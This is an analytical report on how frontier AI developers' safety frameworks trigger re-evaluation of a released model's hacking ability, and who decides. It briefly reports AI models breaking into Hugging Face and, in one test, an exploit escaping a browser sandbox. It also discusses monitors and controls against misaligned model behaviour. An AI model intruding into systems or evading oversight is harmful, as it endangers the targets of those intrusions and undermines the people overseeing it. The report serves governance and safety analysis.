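Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They then send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

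The chief executive and the RSO can normally approve the report by themselves, while the Board and the Trust receive notice and don't vote. The Board and the Trust's explicit approval is needed only when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is an argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, for example because attackers could already get the same help from a competitor.

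The Trust has some influence even without a vote. It would elect a majority of the Board under the share structure that Anthropic proposed for its stock market listing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Since version 3.2 of the policy, the Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic must grant the request, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. The Trust also gets regular briefings that cover capability evaluations. Trustees worried about signs of drift in cyber capabilities could therefore get an outside review, but the policy gives them no power to order a new test.

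Unless the Trust requests it, outside review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the automated AI research threshold. Even a large improvement in a model's hacking ability would therefore not by itself make outside review compulsory.

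When a review does happen, the reviewer gets a nearly complete report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their concerns. These rules protect candour well, but the comments can arrive after the chief executive and the RSO have decided. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

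The schedule can also delay reporting of new evidence by about seven months, because Risk Reports can be six months apart and each can stop 30 days before its publication date. Outside review can take longer to appear. The August 2026 report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its outside review of one section on 5 November, 113 days later.

The policy does not require anyone at Anthropic to decide whether evidence from use calls for a new cyber evaluation. The obvious candidate is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, approves relevant decisions about models and oversees the resources for carrying the policy out. After a worrying report from the threat intelligence team, the RSO could presumably ask for a test immediately, but could also wait for the next model without breaking any rule.

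That limits what the policy's internal checks can achieve. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. At least one Board member must be able to receive reports about the RSO. In March 2026 the company published an expanded procedure that lets employees ask informally about possible violations. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. But all these people are looking for violations of the policy's text, and deciding not to test after an unexpected cyber finding wouldn't violate it.

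The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed, so outsiders can see when Anthropic removes a trigger but can't prevent it.

### Version 3.4 against the seven-part checklist

The middle column of the table lists version 3.4's provisions for off-cycle analyses, and the right column applies them to the earlier example of a released model that turns out to be much better at hacking than its evaluation suggested.

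| Part | Off-cycle analyses in version 3.4 | Unexpected hacking ability in a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A more capable public model, or an internal model with greater misalignment or research risks | None |
| Baseline | Models whose listed risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | No cyber baseline |
| Threshold | "Significantly" more capable or risky, with no number | None |
| Person responsible | Anthropic "determines"; the RSO interprets the policy | The RSO, by implication |
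| Deadline | 30 days for internal models; none given for public ones | None; the next Risk Report need not cover it |
| Test to be run | An analysis, with no particular evaluation | None |
| Consequence | Publication of the analysis | None |

The off-cycle rule has a recognizable signal, a baseline and, in one of its two cases, a 30-day deadline. The deadline is weakened by its starting point, because the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination and the policy doesn't limit how long that can take. If the evidence arrived in June and Anthropic made its determination in September, an analysis in October could still be on time.

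For unexpected hacking ability, the policy partly establishes who is responsible, but none of the rest of the process. Anthropic could fix much of this with a short addition that names cyber as a threat to reassess and gives the Responsible Scaling Officer a set number of days to decide whether a report about a model in use warrants a test.

### The November 2026 determination on automated research

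Anthropic has been much more precise about automated AI research. A model meets this threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Even if no single model can do this, AI can meet the threshold by "dramatically" accelerating progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without that help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

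Even this definition took several attempts. Version 3.1 clarified that the doubling refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that it would not count if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic had used a related threshold before version 3, and in February 2026 it said that this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it liked. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Doubt about a measurement thus led Anthropic to do extra work, as a good re-evaluation trigger would.

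In November 2026 Anthropic apparently concluded that it had met the newer threshold. Zinner quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November, in which the company said it had reached this determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Eight days earlier, it had written in another amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November amendment, it also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

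The wording deserves some caution because it comes from a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, the date Zinner gives for the original filing, and Observer reports an amendment on 10 November. These dates agree with Zinner's chronology but don't confirm the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

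The other evidence makes the determination believable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in the August report, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

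By autumn the evidence was stronger. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

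An interval that includes 2 can't show whether progress has doubled. The phrase "observe or expect" lets Anthropic act anyway, which makes sense because benchmark trends appear only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a result. METR could not publish some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company had redacted them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup could help others go faster. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

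It is less clear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. The company's plans at this threshold include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It also plans to make its testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Both measures would produce useful evidence about cyber abilities.

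However, unless the Trust requests one, an outside review is compulsory only for a Risk Report that covers a highly capable *model*. The determination rests on the pace of progress across models, and Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could read its rule as requiring a review or not. The safer reading is that the determination should trigger one, since otherwise the company could meet the threshold through dramatic acceleration without ever having a model that required a review.

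The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to improve future ones. It also reports that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. The 14-day wait doesn't require another cyber evaluation during that time.

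Faster progress also makes the policy's reporting schedule less adequate for cyber. If capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, they advance about as much in the six months allowed between Risk Reports as they used to in a year. Version 2's compute condition would have shortened the interval in response, but version 3.4 keeps the six-month limit however fast the models improve.

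## What prompts a new cyber assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and who decides?

Unlike Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists hacking among the dangers the company must measure and sets two thresholds for it. But OpenAI has to measure this danger only when the company deploys a model or changes how it offers one. If customers start getting much more out of an unchanged model, the framework doesn't clearly require a new test. A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, comes closer to requiring one, but only for models subject to EU law.

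### Which deployments OpenAI has to assess

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, OpenAI's protections against it and how well they work. A separate Capabilities Report contains the test results.

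The framework gives four examples of deployments it covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant ones used only inside the company
- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes its reports "no longer reasonably applicable", such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features
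- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

The third example applies even if the model's weights stay the same. If OpenAI gave an old model new tools that let it work unattended for days, the original test might no longer reflect what the product can do, and the framework would call for a new one.

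The rule on updates is harder to apply because the framework requires OpenAI to measure an unexpected gain only when it already has some reason to suspect that an update brought one. Ordinary product benchmarks or users' reports could provide that reason. A footnote adds that models OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for a company that releases many variants, but it requires someone to look for the exceptions.

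All four examples describe something that OpenAI does. Suppose the released model in the earlier example were OpenAI's, and by October a customer's new scaffold had enabled it to break into well-defended networks. OpenAI would have deployed nothing new. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could still decide that the scaffold had changed the deployment conditions, because the four examples don't exhaust the rule and SAG settles ambiguous cases. But that would be a broad reading of the text, which mentions only changes that OpenAI makes itself.

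The reference to existing Safeguards Reports narrows the rule further. If a model is rated High and has a report covering the risks at that level, an update needs a new assessment only if the updated model might plausibly be Critical. Critical is the highest rating, so new evidence of a Critical model's hacking ability can't raise the rating, though it can show that the safeguards are no longer enough.

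Once the framework applies, OpenAI runs automated tests called Scalable Evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The SAG can accept the result or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert attacks on the model or tests by outsiders. OpenAI could use the same procedure on a model it has already deployed.

### What version 2 says about evidence from use

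Version 2 of the framework has one sentence on reassessment, in which OpenAI says it monitors "the technical landscape" for changes in elicitation techniques and will "reassess our evaluations as needed". This follows a statement that one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model may do in use.

This leaves unclear whether OpenAI would retest a released model or only improve its tests for the next one. "The technical landscape" probably includes a scaffold that researchers publish, but may not include one that investigators find in a customer's account. The words "as needed" leave the timing to OpenAI.

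The framework commits OpenAI more firmly to reviewing safeguards. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected, it will check the information and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". A new jailbreak could prompt such a review, and a surprising intrusion might too. But the review need not include a capability test, because the SAG judges safeguards partly by the capability level in the existing Capabilities Report. If that level is below the model's actual capability, the SAG could conclude that weak safeguards are enough.

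Under the framework, OpenAI uses telemetry mainly to support its claims about safeguards. A Safeguards Report can argue that monitors will stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, and the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments can help show how robust a model is. An investigator who finds a successful attack therefore has a clear reason to ask which safeguard failed, but the framework does not similarly instruct them to ask whether the original capability assessment was wrong.

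OpenAI's early plans tied monitoring more closely to its risk ratings. In its statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said it would be "dynamically updating" its assessment of current frontier models' risk levels to reflect what it learned from evaluation and monitoring. That December, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described the new policy as processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks".

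Version 2 still uses forecasts, but for models in development. A forecast of severe risk can bring an unfinished model under the framework, and a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical needs extra safeguards before release. The framework does not require OpenAI to forecast how much more capability users might get from a model after release, although AISI's results on token budgets suggest such a forecast would be possible.

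OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels in 2025, saying that they played no part in running the framework. As a result, a large increase in capability that stays below High no longer changes a model's rating. This matters less for cyber than it did, because OpenAI's strongest models are now at High or above.

### What a reassessment would have to show

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

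A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) and turn them into working exploits of every severity, without human intervention, across "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

A reassessment of a High model would therefore need to establish whether the flaws the model exploits are new, how well defended its targets are, how many kinds of system it can break into and how much human help it gets. One confirmed zero-day in one product would be a strong reason to run the tests, though it wouldn't meet the definition of Critical. Investigators can provide this evidence only if they record these details when they review an account.

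OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* words the High threshold differently from the framework, describing High models as able either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The first criterion sounds more demanding than the framework and the second less so, since assisting an expert is easier than automating an operation. Someone writing a trigger would have to choose between the framework's wording and the post's. The post also says that OpenAI now plans and evaluates as though each new model could be High, which reduces the risk of missing that threshold at launch.

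If OpenAI rated a model's cyber capability too low, its employees could also use the model widely without protections that the correct rating would have required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber, and notes that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself does something its developers don't want. The framework's table confirms this for High ratings, where only the cyber row requires such safeguards for large-scale internal use.

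The post says version 2 is clearer than the previous version about how tests and safeguards fit together, but "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that safeguards work. That criticism seems right, because OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk but decides for itself what is sufficient.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document explains how OpenAI meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and some internal use where the risk is that a model could get around human oversight.

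OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does. The new definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This change probably doesn't lead to earlier cyber reassessments, because a model needs about as much hacking ability as before to move up a tier. The new document sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers, and the second and third take most of their wording from the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

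For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update the Model Report, where it records its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for considering the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". OpenAI gives as examples a material change in capability through further training, a material increase in risk from how the model is used or integrated into OpenAI's systems, and a serious incident. It must complete a new risk assessment before updating the report.

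The October intrusions in the example would plausibly meet this condition. If OpenAI had accepted the risks on the grounds that the model could not break into defended networks, and customers then showed that it could, that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI says its risk assessments include state-of-the-art evaluations, so a new cyber test would probably follow. However, the rule sets no deadline and doesn't specify which evaluation to run. It also covers only models subject to the EU Act, though the results of a new test would apply to the same weights wherever OpenAI sold them.

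OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code.

The first exception is a problem if OpenAI relies on it without testing, because capability can drift even when the weights haven't changed. The second exception lets OpenAI skip the report on the old model because a stronger one is coming, even if customers will keep using the old one. The stronger model might also be delayed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

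A section on "light touch evaluations" allows OpenAI to run smaller tests when it has "reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed". An evidence-based trigger should lead to a quick cyber test like this after a surprising report. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these tests. The results would help it decide whether to update a Model Report, so if it skips the tests, it may never find the reasonable grounds that would oblige it to do a full assessment.

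OpenAI also has an incident response plan. Incident reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. OpenAI then rates each incident's severity, notifies the right teams and investigates the cause, scope and impact. The plan, as the framework describes it, doesn't include a capability evaluation, but a serious incident can still lead to one through the rule on Model Reports.

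A less prominent provision could help more than any of these. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it will document why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For a model that failed its hacking tests, OpenAI could write down before launch that one confirmed intrusion into a defended network would invalidate its reasoning. It would then have a baseline and a threshold specific to that model. But OpenAI could also satisfy the provision with a general reference to improved capabilities.

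OpenAI reviews the framework itself at least every 12 months, considering changes in model capabilities, incidents elsewhere in the industry and new safety practices. The review could lead OpenAI to improve its triggers for new assessments, but it would not test any particular model.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI used this process for Astra before the model's release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports that internal evaluations "over the past few days" showed large advances in coding and hacking. Based on those results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded the night before publication that it could not rule out Critical capability.

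OpenAI acted on an alarming but inconclusive result, as developers should. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. It also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI based this on public and private benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 newer, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than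 GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

The expert assessments provided more direct evidence. Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

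These results are strong evidence for the first definition of Critical, because they involve unknown flaws in well-defended software. ExploitBench alone would not have been enough, since it uses known flaws. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems and the September post describes only a few targets. The definition also requires that no human intervene, while OpenAI's plain-language summary refers to no person "guiding each step", which would allow occasional help. The post doesn't explain how much steering the experts did, though OpenAI may have had more evidence than it described.

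None of this published evidence came from monitoring. Astra had no outside customers yet, so customer telemetry couldn't have contributed, and OpenAI doesn't attribute any of the evidence to its monitoring of internal use. The evaluations instead led OpenAI to extend that monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will raise a rating when its own tests support doing so, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the evidence came from customer telemetry.

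The same is true of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI announced on 5 November, according to its *Safety* newsroom page. The model was rated Critical at launch, according to CNA's headline. As a new model, it would have needed an assessment anyway.

### Did the Critical rating require OpenAI to stop?

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold to work out further protections. The text of version 2 is slightly narrower and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it controls when the halt ends.

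In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Fortune describes Astra as already Critical at that point, but OpenAI was still saying only that it might be. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It declined to give a date for general availability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

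So by the time the formal rating could have required a halt, OpenAI considered the problem solved. The August pauses still had a real effect, because OpenAI lost time and research to them. But a less careful developer could avoid a halt by leaving a model at "cannot rule out" until its safeguards were ready. A trigger should therefore require the developer to act on reasonable suspicion as well as on the final rating. OpenAI did so in August, but version 2 of the framework requires much less. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start work on safeguards, and a model that it forecasts to reach Critical needs additional ones.

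Outsiders also can't compare Astra's protections with a standard written in advance, because Version 2 of the framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published that update by mid-November 2026. On 18 August, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin called this a rewrite, which is a reasonable reading of the plans but stronger than OpenAI's own wording.

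On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal, and said it was still working on a framework "to codify these practices". Version 2 therefore still seems to be the current text, though OpenAI's practice has moved beyond it.

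OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes some newer practices at the company. A model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. It now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings.

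These reviews should catch more problems before release. But external deployment is the last stage, so a released model faces no further review of this kind. OpenAI could fix this in the rewrite by treating certain evidence from use like an application for a new stage. The model would then have to pass another review to stay deployed externally.

### From a cyber team to the board

OpenAI's staff run the evaluations and compile the Capabilities Report, but in August there was a dispute over which staff do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.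 The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that senior people are responsible for individual subjects. This need not hinder cyber reassessment, because one person can act quickly on a worrying report. But the report may come from the people who investigate misuse or handle security incidents, and version 2 does not instruct them to pass evidence about capability to the cyber lead.

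The Capabilities Report then goes to the SAG, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges how capable the model is, considers the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the chair and members to renewable one-year terms.

The same executive makes the final decision on deployment and on accepting remaining risk, and can do so without the SAG. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". This prevents the SAG from delaying an urgent response, but it also means the SAG can't insist on a new cyber test if the chief executive doesn't want one.

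The board's Safety and Security Committee can review such decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them or order a different course of action. On paper, this gives OpenAI's board more power over individual decisions than Anthropic's board, which normally only receives notice under Anthropic's policy. But the committee can only review decisions it knows about. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG and the SAG's reasoning. If an analyst's finding never reaches the SAG, there may be no record of a decision not to test.

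Version 2 has a faster route for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly, for instance because of "a change in our understanding of model safety". OpenAI can ask the SAG to handle a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. This route would suit the October intrusions well, but Version 2 doesn't specify who must make the request or how quickly the SAG must answer.

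Evidence from an incident can also reach the top of the company. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would take its completed review to both the SAG and the Safety and Security Committee. For routine decisions, the November post says only that they "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas under version 2 the SAG reviews every covered deployment. The SAG's review may have become optional, or the blog post may just be loosely worded.

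Outside assessors might notice something OpenAI's staff miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to OpenAI's models and systems, which can include its monitoring systems. The assignments ITPro describes cover alignment, monitoring and other safeguards, but not retesting a released model's hacking ability.

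### OpenAI's two frameworks on the seven-part checklist

The table shows how both documents apply to the example of a released model that turns out to be much better at hacking than its evaluation suggested. The Frontier Governance Framework column assumes the model is subject to the EU AI Act.

| Part | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A new or changed deployment; evidence from use only if the SAG stretches the rule | Grounds to doubt the basis for accepting the risk, including a serious incident |
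| Baseline | The existing Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | The Model Report and its documented justification |
| Threshold | A "plausible chance" of reaching a level not yet covered | "Materially undermined", with no number |
| Person responsible | The SAG decides whether the framework applies; the chief executive or a delegate has the final say | Company entities and the Irish subsidiary's board; no named official |
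| Deadline | Before deployment; none for a model already in use | None after new evidence; a check every six months |
| Test to be run | Scalable Evaluations, then a deep dive if the SAG wants one | A systemic risk assessment, with no particular cyber test |
| Consequence | Safeguards to match the rating | An updated report, and more mitigations if the risk is too high |

OpenAI could build a fairly complete trigger by combining its two frameworks. The Frontier Governance Framework has the better signal, because it responds to evidence that undermines an earlier judgement. The Preparedness Framework has the better test and a clearer decision-maker. Neither sets a deadline for acting on evidence from use, but OpenAI could use its handling of Astra as a starting point. It took precautions a few days after new results and confirmed the rating less than four weeks after that.

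## Do other developers' frameworks or the law set firmer triggers?

The EU's Code of Practice sets the firmest trigger. It requires a developer to reassess a released model once evidence undermines the reasons for considering its risks acceptable. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI mostly promise new tests after changes they make themselves. The American state laws require developers to publish their policies and report incidents, but not to retest a model.

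All four companies at least treat hacking as a danger to measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body does too. Anthropic is a member, but version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves cyber out, so the statement now needs qualifying.

### When the developer changes the model

Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". A model reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm "at severe scale".

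A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google DeepMind believes that this could undermine its justification for accepting the risks. To check for new capabilities or better performance, the company runs a less intensive assessment after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Without them, an update that improved hacking but hardly changed the general scores might not trigger a cyber test.

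Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, gives more concrete examples. Under it, Meta publishes a "preparedness report" containing its evaluation results for each new frontier release. It also publishes one when it re-releases a model with significant changes, such as new tools or agent scaffolds, that materially increase dangerous capabilities.

However, Meta's framework also presumes that "non-material" changes to scaffolding, tools or fine-tuning don't change a model's risk rating, even when they increase its capabilities in a dangerous field. Meta therefore has to judge whether a new scaffold is material before testing the model with it. This is workable for obviously trivial changes, but it is a poor way to discover that a change has had a surprising effect.

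Meta reassesses models after larger changes. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents on a request. Meta ran evaluations in all its risk areas, including cyber, and kept the same ratings. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) describes an updated model that reached "high risk" before mitigation, though not for loss of control. Upcoming releases prompted both assessments.

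Once Meta tests a model for hacking, its framework has an unusually precise rule for when to test further. Evaluators start with simple, self-contained challenges, give the model ten attempts at each, and count a challenge as solved if any attempt works. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta must run harder tests on realistic targets. Until those tests are done, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and will not deploy it in the planned form.

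A model would reach the 75% figure by succeeding in only about 13% of single attempts if all the challenges in a category were equally hard and the attempts independent. That low bar suits a first screen, which should pick up rare successes. The provisional rating gives Meta a reason to finish the harder tests quickly. The company could use the same arrangement after a surprising report from a customer, but the framework applies it to planned deployments.

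Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026 sets a numerical trigger for fine-tuning. Microsoft runs a first check on any model it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it doesn't know that figure for another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A better scaffold needs no training compute, so it would not trigger this check.

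### Alert thresholds and fixed intervals

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels, to warn the company that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and outside experts consider how close it is to the critical level, and the company prepares a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

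The first version of the framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval, though the company may test more often if rapid progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. This makes the alert thresholds harder for outsiders to judge, because the buffer has to cover improvement until the next assessment, and they can't check whether it does without knowing when that assessment will be.

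Microsoft still checks its most advanced models every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, the company carries out a "deeper capability assessment", which includes hacking tests and a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

The six-monthly check uses benchmarks for general abilities, such as reasoning, tool use and advanced software engineering, that tend to come before dangerous ones. It doesn't measure hacking directly, though Microsoft says it wants to move to more direct tests as the science improves. For now, a model could become much better at intrusions in the hands of a skilled customer while its benchmark scores stayed the same. According to its change log, Microsoft also adjusted how often it repeats the deeper assessment, "to align with emerging industry standards", but the current text gives no interval for it.

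xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, according to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. This is firmer than having no schedule, and the assessment covers offensive hacking. But a year is a long time for a cyber result to stand, given how much AISI found that a larger token budget alone can change it.

### Does evidence from use count?

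All four companies make some room for evidence from use, and none clearly promises a cyber test because of it.

xAI comes closest in the signals it lists. It names four occasions for a smaller evaluation:

- the release of an updated model
- a serious incident
- use or integration into xAI's systems that materially increases risk
- a reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed

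xAI also lists telemetry among the ways it may learn of an incident, along with employees, users and posts on X. Under its framework, xAI "may" run these evaluations, so it could receive strong evidence on all four points, test nothing and still comply. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version it published in December, announced quantitative thresholds, but the June text gives no number for deciding when a cyber evaluation is due.

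Meta uses firmer language. It will update a preparedness report "promptly" if circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment, for example because the model was involved in a "major incident". But the framework doesn't specify a test at this point, so the updated report can describe the incident and new safeguards without any new measurement. And if the model succeeded at something dangerous but caused little damage, that might not count as major.

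This is unfortunate, because Meta already describes well the evidence that should worry it. One of its examples of a high-risk result is a model that breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish, in at least one of ten attempts, without setting off standard alarms. In the earlier example, a customer's new scaffold lets a released model break into defended networks. That customer would have shown something very similar on real targets.

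Google DeepMind says it runs its risk process before and after deployment, "as appropriate". It may update its safeguards and its assessment of the remaining risk in response to what monitoring finds, and the updated assessment can account for capability improvements since the original one. However, the framework doesn't require Google DeepMind to measure the model again.

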